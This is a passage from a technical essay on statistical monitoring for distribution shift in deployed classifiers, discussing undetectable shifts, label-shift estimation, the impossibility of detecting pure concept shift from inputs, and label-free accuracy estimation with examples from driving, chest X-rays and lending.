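then the p-values stay uniform, and no martingale built on $A$ can detect the change. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had shown that a detector for single inputs can do no better than chance on some changes. In their case a monitor might hope to make up for this with more data. Here even an endless stream doesn't help.

The paper also shows how to build such a change from almost any other. Start with a new distribution $T$ that the monitor would catch, and reweight it until every score is as common as it used to be:

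$$q^*(z) = t(z)\,\frac{p_S(A(z))}{t_S(A(z))}$$

Here $t(z)$ is the density of $T$, and $p_S$ and $t_S$ are the densities of the score under the old distribution and under $T$. If 80% of the old images scored high but 40% of the new ones do, each high-scoring new image gets double weight, and each low-scoring one gets one-third weight.

Hallberg Szabadváry tested this on handwriting. He trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, which it recognised with 92.6% accuracy, and used its highest softmax value as the score. He then replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The classifier can only answer with a digit, so all its answers on this stream were wrong. The martingale still behaved just as it did on digits, and the monitor raised no alarm. Letters chosen without this matching made the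 martingale's capital grow exponentially.

### Hidden changes without an adversary

The letters in that example were chosen deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues noted in 2018 that it is trivial to construct changes that disappear when inputs are reduced to a few numbers, but speculated that such changes "may be exceedingly unlikely" without an adversary. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open whether exactly hidden changes are rare or even impossible for the flexible models used in practice.

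For exact cases they are probably right, since nothing makes weather match a confidence distribution. But a change can go unnoticed for a long time without being perfectly hidden. Changes in size and position in the drawings of Wijaya and colleagues went undetected even though no one had matched the scores. In the night-rain example, an imperfect score raised the required number of images from about 1,000 to 130,000.

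A monitor based on confidence scores may also miss this change. When the model overlooks a stop sign, its confidence in "no stop sign" may be as high as at a junction without one. If the model also stays confident about the signs it does find in the rain, a rise in night rain to 10% changes the outcome for fewer than 5 signs in 1,000. The number of junctions with stop signs varies by more than that between routes, so the monitor would be unlikely to notice. If heavy rain lowers the model's confidence in general, the monitor is much more likely to detect the change.

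*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) shows how much of a network's internal state its outputs leave out. The experiments used two published chest X-ray classifiers. Each computes outputs for five findings from 1,024 features, so the features can change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting the outputs. The experiments shifted the features in such a direction, at three strengths in each classifier. A monitor on the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor on the outputs never did. These shifts were harmless by design, because the outputs stayed the same. But on ordinary changes to the images, such as blur, noise and altered brightness, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in only 52%, both with 200 images per batch.

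### Several scores, and scores that learn

One remedy is to monitor more than one score. In Hallberg Szabadváry's example with pairs of numbers, adding a Mahalanobis distance to the score reveals the jump, because the distance responds to the means. This delays detection moderately. With ten martingales, each must reach 200 euros instead of 20 to keep the same false-alarm guarantee, so an ideal score for night rain would need about 1,350 signs instead of 770. But ten scores still reduce an image to ten numbers, and they can't reveal a change that leaves the joint distribution of those numbers the same.

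The October paper also identifies the likelihood ratio $t(z)/p(z)$ as the score with no hidden part for a given change. This ratio measures how much more common an input is after the change than before. Usually nobody knows $t$ in advance, but when the proportions of familiar inputs change, the manufacturer can approximate the ratio because it has night-rain images and can train a classifier to recognise them. This works only for night rain and other scenes the manufacturer thought to label.

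For changes that nobody has named, a monitor can try to learn the score as it goes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, published in October, keep the gambler but let it change its mind at each step:

1. It uses all past inputs to guess when a change may have happened.
2. It trains a classifier to separate the inputs before that point from those after it.
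3. It bets that the next input will score higher on this classifier than an average input from a calibration set collected before monitoring began.

The gambler fixes each bet before the next input arrives, so it cannot profit from hindsight. The method assumes independent inputs and a calibration set independent of the bets. Its limit on false alarms holds exactly only as the calibration set grows without bound, though Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in their tests.

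In one of those tests, only the proportions changed: the share of birds with yellow bills in a stream of photographs rose from 17% to 64%. In one version of the method, a language model proposes the features to bet on, and in most streams it came to propose questions such as whether the picture shows a bird with a yellow beak. That version and a combination of two learning monitors raised the alarm sooner than monitors with fixed scores at the same false-alarm setting. Learning monitors were also faster on clinical notes drafted by an AI system in a rheumatology department, where the change was a real software update.

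A monitor of this kind might detect night rain or the low sun without anyone specifying it in advance. Because its score keeps changing, the theorem about fixed scores doesn't apply to it directly. Some versions compute every bet from one fixed set of image features, and these still can't detect a change that those features don't capture.

Thirty calibration examples would be far too few for the car, however. If 1% of images show night rain, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 does. In that case, a gambler that bets on night rain would win every time it rained at night, even if nothing had changed. The manufacturer would need thousands of calibration images to set fair odds on a scene that rare.

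## Label shift and concept shift without ground truth

The monitors described so far compare images with other images. The stationarity assumption also covers the correct answers, but nobody records those in operation. For example, a car passes a junction without anyone noting whether there was a stop sign. Without ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the model, a monitor can detect a change in the answers only if the images change too. Label shift usually changes the images, because when one kind of object becomes more common, so do pictures of it. A pure concept shift changes the correct answers but not the images, so a monitor without ground truth cannot detect it.

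### Estimating how common each class is

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model predicts it in about 0.1% of new patients. In January, this rises to 5%. Since the model hasn't changed, the patient population must have changed. But 5% is probably not the real rate, because the model misses some cases and produces some false positives.

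The clinic can correct for these errors if it knows how common they are. A model's sensitivity is the share of sick patients that it reports as sick, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients that it reports as healthy. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are sick (the prevalence), the share of positive outputs is

$$q = \text{sens}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{spec})(1-\pi) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi = \frac{q-(1-\text{spec})}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

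Suppose the pneumonia model detects 60% of pneumonia cases and falsely reports pneumonia in 0.04% of the other patients. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 0.1% of its outputs are then positive, as in the example. When the share of positive outputs rises to 5%, the formula gives a prevalence of 8.3%.

For more than two classes the calculation becomes a system of linear equations:

1. On validation data with known answers, the developers count how often the model gives each answer for each true class. This gives the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of all inputs that belong to class $j$ and receive the answer $i$.
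2. They run the model on the new inputs, without labels, and record the share $\mu_i$ of each answer.
3. They solve $Cw = \mu$. Each $w_j$ is the factor by which class $j$ has become more or less common.

The model may be inaccurate or biased, as long as the errors in $C$ are known. Lipton and colleagues list three conditions. Every class that occurs now must have occurred in the validation data. $C$ must be invertible, which it is not if the model cannot tell two classes apart at all. The shift must also be a pure label shift, meaning that $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, is unchanged. Epidemiologists described an estimator of this kind in 1966 for correcting screening test results.

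When all three conditions hold, the model's output frequencies change if and only if the class frequencies change. Stable output frequencies are then good evidence that the class frequencies have not changed, and the test can work with few inputs. For example, if a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% raises positive outputs from 13.5% to 30.5%. About 35 inputs are enough to detect that with 80% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from the reference data and compared the model's outputs before and after. This detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels.

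However, the third condition assumes most of what the car manufacturer wants to show. A pure label shift leaves the miss rate per stop sign unchanged, as Lipton and colleagues prove in their first lemma. The estimator therefore cannot detect a rise in the miss rate above 0.002, but it can estimate the share of junctions that have stop signs. If that share doubles from 10% to 20%, a model with a miss rate of 0.0015 misses 0.30 signs per thousand junctions instead of 0.15.

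### One rise in the outputs, two explanations

If the way a class looks may also change, very different situations can produce the same outputs. The table compares the rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% with a case where prevalence stays at 10% but the model produces more false positives.

| | Validation | Prevalence triples | Specificity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% | 10% |
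| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 76.1% |
| Positive outputs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.5% | 77.5% |
| Positive outputs that are correct | 67% | 89% | 30% |

The formula gives a prevalence of 30% in both changed cases, but in one the model is almost as accurate as before and its positive reports are more reliable, while in the other seven in ten positive reports are wrong.

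Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check whether each class still looks the same. The clinic weights its validation images by class, using the weights from the estimator, and tests whether the reweighted set resembles the new images. The comparison has to use the model's inner features or some other summary of the images, because with two possible answers and two classes, some set of class weights always makes the outputs match. If a new scanner had caused the false positives by putting a haze over the X-rays, the hazy images would resemble neither the old images of sick patients nor those of healthy ones, and the check would probably find a mismatch.

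The check cannot separate the two cases if the false positives look like real ones. Suppose two ninths of the patients without pneumonia now have a harmless condition that looks exactly like pneumonia on an X-ray. They make up 20% of all patients, so together with the 10% who really have pneumonia, 30% of the images look like pneumonia. The model handles the look-alikes as it handles the sick, which gives a specificity of

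$$\tfrac{7}{9}\times 0.95 + \tfrac{2}{9}\times 0.10 = 0.761$$

This is the specificity in the last column. The images now have exactly the distribution they would have if prevalence had tripled, so no test on the images can distinguish the two cases. This assumes that the second disease looks exactly like pneumonia, which is extreme. A real second disease would differ a little, and whether the check detects the difference would depend on the features it uses and the number of X-rays, as with any comparison of two batches.

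### Rare classes

Classes that matter for safety are often rare. If prevalence triples from 0.1% to 0.3% while sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, positive outputs rise only from 5.09% to 5.26%, because nearly all of them are false positives from healthy patients. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 130,000 inputs to detect this rise with 80% probability, which would take a clinic three and a half years at 100 X-rays a day. If the clinic knew the correct diagnoses, about 3,200 patients would be enough.

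Lipton and colleagues point out that when a monitor looks back over a fixed period, a longer period makes its estimate more precise but less current. When the class is rare, the clinic can hardly rely on a longer period, because an outbreak would be over long before the estimate settled.

Even 130,000 inputs are enough only if the clinic knows the model's specificity almost perfectly. A fall in specificity from 95% to 94.83% raises the rate of positive outputs by 0.17 percentage points, the same rise that the tripled prevalence produces. If the clinic measured specificity on 10,000 healthy patients, the standard error of that measurement is 0.22 points, which is larger than the rise the clinic is trying to detect.

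With fewer inputs, the estimate can become absurd. If 0.1% of patients are sick and the clinic looks at 1,000 of them, it expects about 51 positive outputs. In roughly four samples out of ten it will get fewer than 50 by chance, and the formula then gives a negative prevalence. Lipton and colleagues note that their method may produce negative weights for rare classes, and they set these to zero before retraining a model. Their bound on the error shows where the trouble comes from:

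$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation inputs, $m$ the number of new inputs, $k$ the number of classes and $c$ a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, measures how well the model separates the classes. It is small when a class is rare, because even for a perfect classifier it equals the frequency of the rarest class. In the example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is about 0.09 at a prevalence of 10%. At 0.1% it is about 0.0009, which makes the factor in front of the bracket ten thousand times larger.

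With a specificity of 99.9% instead of 95%, positive outputs would rise from 0.19% to 0.37%, and the test would need only about 6,000 inputs. For the car, the rare class might be a stop paddle held by a road worker. The manufacturer could estimate how often these occur if its model almost never mistakes anything else for a paddle, but not if it mistakes one in ten red umbrellas for one.

### Why no input monitor detects a pure concept shift

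A small change to the clinic example makes the shift undetectable from the images and the model's outputs. Suppose prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, but half of the sick patients now come so early that their X-rays still look healthy. Then 10% of the images look like pneumonia and 90% look healthy, as before. The model still gives 13.5% positive outputs, the estimator still returns a prevalence of 10%, and the check on the reweighted images passes. But sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 47.5%, and missed cases per thousand patients have risen from 10 to 105.

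Although prevalence changed, this is a concept shift, because $p(x)$ is the same and $p(y \mid x)$ is not. A healthy-looking X-ray used to mean a healthy patient and now means pneumonia in one case out of nine. That no monitor of inputs can detect such a change takes only a few lines to prove. Let $A$ be any rule that decides from the inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and perhaps some random numbers $U$ of its own, whether to raise an alarm. In a pure concept shift, the sequence of inputs has the same distribution as before, so

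$$d = P(A(X_1,\dots,X_n,U)=\text{alarm} \mid \text{changed}) = P(A(X_1,\dots,X_n,U)=\text{alarm} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \alpha$$

The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-d} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha} = 1$$

The proof holds for any $n$ and whatever $A$ calculates, so more data doesn't help. Hallberg Szabadváry found blind spots in one fixed score, and a different score, or one that keeps learning, may detect the changes it misses. Here every score fails, including the learned scores of Zhou and colleagues, because the data they would learn from also have the same distribution as before.

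The model's outputs, confidence and inner features all count as inputs in this sense, since the model calculates them from the image. Explanations of its answers count too. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor how much each input variable contributes to the model's output. In one of their examples, a model adds two numbers, and the numbers swap ranges. The sums keep the same distribution but the contributions change, so the method detects a change that a monitor of outputs would miss. This change is harmless to the model because the correct answer is still the sum. If the rule for the correct answers changed instead, the contributions would stay the same and the method would miss it. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't overcome the known impossibility results.

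*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists disagreement between several models as a signal that can reveal concept drift. The proof rules this out for pure concept shift if all the models were trained on old data, because their disagreement then also depends only on the inputs. It would work if one of the models had been trained on recent labels, but someone would have to collect those labels.

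Suppose the stop-sign car's model has learned to ignore signs with a certain small plate, because they have never applied to cars. A new law then makes them binding. If they account for 1% of the stop signs that now count, the miss rate rises from 0.0015 to about 0.0115, nearly six times the limit. A manufacturer who was 90% sure that the rules would stay the same is still 90% sure after a year without alarms. Having someone read the official gazette would work better, because the change would appear there before it took effect. The proof doesn't apply to the gazette because it isn't calculated from camera images.

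### Experiments with exchanged answers

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for TabPFN, a model that predicts one column of a table from the others after seeing some labelled rows. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model on each new batch, without using the batch's correct labels, and measures how the model responds. They simulated both kinds of shift on ten data sets. For label shift, they drew a batch with very different class proportions but kept the distribution of inputs within each class the same. For concept shift, they left the inputs unchanged and swapped the class labels, so that, for example, every "yes" became a "no".

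The table gives the monitor's AUROC for telling changed batches from unchanged ones. The "no change" column gives the procedure's result when no change has occurred.

| Data set | No change | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost in the concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census records) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 91.3 |
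| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
| Covertype (forest plots) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 |
| Bank Marketing (customer records) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 |
| Diabetes Readmission (hospital records) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 77.3 |
| UCI Heart (heart patients) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52.2 |

The concept shift reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points across the ten data sets. On nine of them, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. The exception was Covertype, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to their own procedure, in which they sampled the batch by class and so slightly altered the inputs while exchanging the labels. The monitor responded to this change in the inputs, and would presumably have responded in the same way if the labels had stayed correct.

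By contrast, the monitor detected the label shifts with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven data sets, although they hardly changed the model's accuracy. It missed them on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the classes have such similar inputs that even a large change in class proportions barely alters the input distribution. The invertibility condition of Lipton and colleagues addresses the same problem. The result for UCI Heart is hard to interpret because the monitor separated batches there even without a shift.

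An alarm after a harmless label shift is a nuisance if the monitor is used for protection, but it is correct if the monitor is used as evidence that validation conditions still hold, because the label mix has changed. Failing to respond when labels are exchanged is a problem for both uses.

These experiments used one model, two random seeds and only the most extreme shifts. This hardly matters for concept shift, because the proof already determines the result and the experiment mainly confirms that no information about the answers leaked into the monitor. The label shift figures are probably optimistic because they come from a complete change in the class proportions. A class that tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% of cases would be far harder to detect.

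Solozobov did something similar with 1.37 million loans from the American lending platform Lending Club, covering eleven years. His toolkit monitors four quantities that can be computed without knowing repayments: the distributions of the input variables, of the credit scores and of the model's confidence, and the entropy of its predictions. When he changed the outcomes of loans but not the applications, all four stayed exactly the same in every period. This is a preprint by a single independent author, and the result is expected because none of the four quantities depends on the outcomes. It is still a useful check on a monitoring toolkit, and a manufacturer can repeat it in an afternoon by exchanging some labels, running the monitor, and recording in the assurance argument that it did not detect the change.

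In consumer lending, such a change could go unnoticed for months or years. According to Solozobov, a fraud team learns whether a decision was right after 30 to 180 days, while a consumer lender learns after 12 to 36 months, when the loan matures.

### Do answers change while inputs stay the same?

One could reply that concept shift rarely happens in isolation, because real changes tend to affect several things at once. A change in the correct answers would then usually come with a change in the inputs, which an input monitor can react to. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes this dependence as a limitation, since such detectors miss a change in $p(y \mid x)$ unless the inputs also change. The strength of the reply depends on how often the two changes occur together.

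Whether one can assume that there is no concept shift depends first on the kind of data. Mougan and colleagues argue that this assumption often holds for images and text, because what a dog looks like stays the same from one data set to the next. They do not extend it to tables, and give the example of predicting what people buy before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction, stating that changes in $p(x)$ prevail in computer vision, where people label images consistently, while changes in $p(y \mid x)$ are common in tables, where important variables are missing. Both papers make general statements rather than counting cases, though the second also studies 7,650 pairs of places whose data on income, moving house and health insurance differ.

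A missing variable can change the answers without any change in the underlying rules. Let $z$ be something that affects the answer but is not among the inputs. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose applicants who give the same answers on a loan form default 4% of the time when jobs are plentiful and 9% of the time in a recession. If the form doesn't ask about the economy, the correct risk estimate for those answers rises after a downturn. A recession would probably also change who applies and what incomes they report, but those changes may come later or be too small to notice.

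A road image also lacks some variables that determine the correct answer, such as the country, since the same sign may have different legal effects on either side of a border. Once the car records its position, the country becomes an input, and a previously invisible change in $p(y \mid x)$ becomes a visible change in $p(x)$. The GPS check of Kläs and colleagues does this, among other things. Recording the date could do the same for a change caused by a law with a known starting day.

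Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, tried to measure how much the two kinds of change matter in real data. They split five recorded streams (credit cards, electricity, network traffic, forest cover and weather) into periods and, for each period, trained a model of the rule that links inputs to answers. Applying the rule from one period to the inputs from another let them change the inputs alone or the rule alone. They then trained five common kinds of model on 400 examples and tested them on 200 new ones, repeating this 500 times per stream.

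Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule linking inputs to labels both made worse results more likely, but the effects were much weaker than in the artificial streams that researchers usually test on. For four of the five kinds of model, input changes did slightly more harm than rule changes, even though Hinder and colleagues had strengthened some of the rule changes by flipping labels. In the credit-card and network streams, the natural rule change was too weak to use.

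These findings count against the idea that concept shift is the main danger in practice, at least for streams like these. They are less informative about rare, severe cases. Five streams are a small sample, and a model trained on each period may smooth over small changes in the rule. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a change that does not affect the inputs is found only where somebody collects the correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues and Solozobov both had to create pure concept shifts by altering labels, perhaps because such shifts are rare, or perhaps only because few archives contain them.

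The reply can be put into numbers. Let $s$ be the share of concept shifts that come with a change in the inputs, and suppose, generously, that the monitor always detects that change. For the other concept shifts it raises an alarm only as often as it does when nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{(1-s)(1-\alpha)} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

| Share of concept shifts with a visible input change | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of no concept shift, starting from 90% |
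|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 94.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.9% |

A better detector or a longer period without alarms cannot raise these figures, because the remaining concept shifts stay invisible. In the earlier calculation for the limit of 0.002, the manufacturer needed a ratio of about 222. Reaching that ratio here would require that no more than one concept shift in 222 occur without a visible change in the images. That may well be true of road signs, since a new rule often comes with a new design, but nobody has the collection of past cases needed to show it. It seems unlikely for tables with missing variables.

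The input change that accompanies a concept shift must also stand out from all the other changes. In Solozobov's loan data, ordinary changes over eleven years pushed his combined warning score to its maximum in the later periods, before he had altered the data. He also cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every statistical test for changed inputs gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in practice. COVID-19 triggered an alarm on the Ontario X-rays, although the change did little harm. Where inputs change all the time, a monitor sensitive enough to detect the side effects of a concept shift will raise alarms most of the time, and few of them will reflect a change in the correct answers.

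The benchmark by Lukats and colleagues gives little help in choosing a monitor for this purpose. They found 61 publications on detecting drift without labels, but only ten described a method that met their criteria, which included needing no labels at any stage and being specified precisely enough to implement. They tested seven of these methods on eleven real data streams, only one of which had a record of when changes occurred. On the other ten, they judged each detector by how well a classifier performed when using it, and they warn that this measure favours detectors that raise frequent alarms.

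They recommend three detectors, depending on the measure. Two compare recent inputs with slightly older ones, and the third renews its reference data regularly and after every alarm. That suits a company that wants to retrain its model whenever something changes, but in an assurance argument the comparison has to be with the validation set. If a stream changes slowly enough, each month resembles the one before, and a detector with a moving reference may raise no alarm even after the inputs have drifted far from anything the developers tested.

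## Detecting failures without labels

COVID-19 set off the input monitor on the Ontario X-rays, although the diagnostic model kept working about as well as before. Operators would rather have an alarm that goes off when the model starts making more mistakes, and several research groups have built monitors for this purpose. Without labels, such a monitor has to infer mistakes from the inputs and the model's outputs, which requires an assumption. The stop-sign manufacturer has to decide whether that assumption is easier to defend than the stationarity assumption it replaces.

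### Novelty and error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor should reject wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and judge a monitor by how well it flags inputs outside that set. If the model still classifies a darkened photograph correctly, a monitor that accepts the photograph is right by this standard but wrong by the usual one, which is whether it flags unusual inputs.

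Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector to measure the gap between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting the model's errors. They paired each of three familiar collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three altered by an attacker's algorithm to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, the simulated detector could flag exactly those. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors, and it did worse on the other kinds of change. They conclude that very good novelty scores can give a false impression of safety.

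A perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, misses only the model's errors on familiar images. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of familiar images and images of new classes, and the model gets every image of a new class wrong. If it also gets 5% of the familiar images wrong, the detector catches 95% of all errors. If it gets 20% wrong, the detector catches 83%. The share of errors missed therefore depends on the model's error rate on familiar images and on how many unfamiliar images the evaluator adds.

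The validation test has already counted these errors, so they weaken the detector's protection more than its value as evidence. Alarms on images that the model classifies correctly are a bigger problem for evidence, and many of the perfect detector's alarms on the altered images were of this kind. One brightness change lowered a model's accuracy by about 13 percentage points but left it above 80%, and Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether such images are out of distribution.

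They also compared six real detectors, and the one that caught the most errors was not the one that caught the most unfamiliar images. One easy improvement was to fit the detector only on training images that the model classifies correctly. This raised the average share of errors that a simple detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about agents that learn by trial and error. An unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision, and in their experiments harmless unknown situations were difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

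Cheng and colleagues set two requirements for any detector that supports a safety claim. The detector must accept only inputs inside the stated operating domain, and the model must be certain on every input the detector accepts. The model's own confidence does not count as certainty, because it can be too high. Developers would instead check whether the answer is correct and how the model responds to slightly altered copies of the input. They can test each requirement separately.

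If the second requirement held without exception and the answers the model was certain of were always correct, the manufacturer would not need to worry about the proportions of different kinds of image. The model would be right on every image it accepted. But developers can only test a sample. Suppose 0.1% of the accepted images in the sample break the requirement, and all of them show rain at night. If night rain becomes ten times as common, about 1% of accepted images will break it, so the proportions still matter.

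### Which changes do harm

Guérin and colleagues mention another possible definition, under which a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on the whole set falls below a chosen limit. They set this aside as a different problem from the one most detection research addresses, but it is close to the manufacturer's problem.

Whether a change is harmful depends on where the model makes its mistakes. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the model gets input $x$ wrong, and let $r(x)$ be the density of $x$ in operation divided by its density in validation. Under covariate shift, the error rate in operation is the validation error with each input weighted by $r$, a formula that Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use. Subtracting the validation error rate gives

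$$\text{accuracy lost} = E_{\text{val}}\big[(r(x)-1)\,e(x)\big]$$

An input adds to the loss if it has become more common ($r>1$) and the model sometimes gets it wrong. Inputs that the model always gets right add nothing, however common they become. The table shows two invented changes that each move 10% of the car's stop-sign encounters from one kind of scene to another.

| Kind of scene | Miss rate | Share in validation | Share after change A | Share after change B |
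|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | 0.1% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Rain at night | 1% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Well-lit junction, dry weather | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.18%** | **0.27%** | **0.17%** |

In change A, night rain doubles, so $r-1$ is 1 and the term for night rain is $1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Ordinary streets become rarer, which lowers the miss rate by 0.0001. The net rise of 0.0009 takes the miss rate over the 0.2% limit. In change B, the model always gets the extra scenes right, so the miss rate falls by 0.0001. If well-lit junctions rose to 60% at the expense of ordinary streets, the reduction would be five times as large and the miss rate would fall to 0.13%.

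The identity assumes covariate shift and also requires that every operational input could have occurred in validation. For a sign design that did not exist at the time of the test, $r$ is infinite and the formula gives no result.

When both conditions hold, the manufacturer can calculate the harm directly if it has a list of scene types with a miss rate for each. The methods below are meant to work without that list.

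### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If the model is 90% confident on average, it should be right 90% of the time. Networks are often overconfident on changed inputs, however, so Garg and colleagues use a threshold on confidence instead:

1. They run the model on labelled validation images and record its error rate, say 8%.
2. They find the confidence level below which exactly 8% of those images fall.
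3. In operation, they count the share of unlabelled images below that level. If it is 12%, they estimate the error rate at 12%.

The number of images below the threshold has to match the number the model gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same images. Instead of stationarity, the method relies on the assumption that the two numbers still match after the change, with the threshold fixed on the old data.

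The table shows how far, on average, each of three estimates was from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard correction of the model's confidence. "Two models" estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models give different answers.

| Change | Average confidence | Two models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
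| ImageNet, artificial corruption | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in every row, but it gave poor estimates for new subtypes, which arise when a model trained on some members of a broad category is given others. A redesigned stop sign would be a new subtype of a known class.

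Even the best result is too imprecise to detect the rise in the car's miss rate. In operation, no labels show which images contain stop signs, so the manufacturer could only estimate the error rate over all images. If one image in ten contains a stop sign, a rise in the miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.002 adds 0.005 percentage points to that overall rate. The smallest average estimation error in the table, 0.8 percentage points, is 160 times as large.

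Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Except for special kinds of model, labelled validation data and unlabelled operational data are enough to determine a model's accuracy in operation only if some assumption about the change also determines $p(y \mid x)$ in operation. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model for the new conditions.

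Suppose half of the validation images contain a stop sign, and 90% of the images with a sign look red, as do 30% of the others. A model that reports a sign whenever the image looks red has an error rate of 20%, and 60% of images look red. Later, 75% of images look red. If stop signs have become more common but look the same as before (label shift), the error rate has fallen to 15%. If red images have become more common but are as likely as before to contain a sign (covariate shift), it has risen to 21.9%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates the error rate from them must be wrong in at least one.

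### Testing against a margin

Estimates of accuracy contain errors, and a safety argument needs a limit on how often these errors lead to the wrong conclusion. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, provide one under stated conditions:

1. They compute twelve signals from the model's outputs, such as its highest confidence and its energy score.
2. On labelled validation images, they train a small second model to turn these signals into a probability that the answer is correct.
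3. They average this probability over a labelled test set and over the unlabelled images from operation.
4. They test whether the second average is lower than the first by more than a margin $m$.

The filter starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data contradict this hypothesis strongly enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A sample that is too small will therefore usually produce "inconclusive". An ordinary detector raises no alarm on such a sample, which a careless reader may take as a sign that nothing is wrong.

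If the guarantee holds, a "suitable" verdict is strong evidence that accuracy has held up. At a 5% significance level, the filter returns "suitable" at most 5% of the time when accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. If it returns "suitable" 80% of the time when accuracy has held up, the likelihood ratio is at least 16. A manufacturer that was 90% sure beforehand that accuracy had held up would then be 99.3% sure.

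The guarantee depends on calibration. If the second model says that 1,000 answers each have a 90% chance of being correct, about 900 of them should be correct, in operation as well as in validation. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which it overstates accuracy on average. The filter can correct for known errors by using the margin

$$m' = m + \delta_{\text{val}} - \delta_{\text{op}}$$

If the tolerated loss is 3 points and the second model overstates accuracy by 2 points in operation but not in validation, the test has to use a margin of 1 point. Pouget and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee anything about false "suitable" verdicts without knowing $\delta_{\text{op}}$. They suggest occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from operation to measure it. The manufacturer would have to assume that $\delta_{\text{op}}$ stays constant between samples, a narrower assumption than stationarity.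 But the same labelled sample would also measure the model's accuracy directly.

Pouget and colleagues left out the correction and set the margin to zero in their experiments. On satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of those. However, the experiments reuse the same data many times. They combine only 46 different batches of "operational" images, 30 of them from changed conditions, with 210 choices of validation data and three trained models. The result is encouraging for land use in satellite images, but it covers few independent changes.

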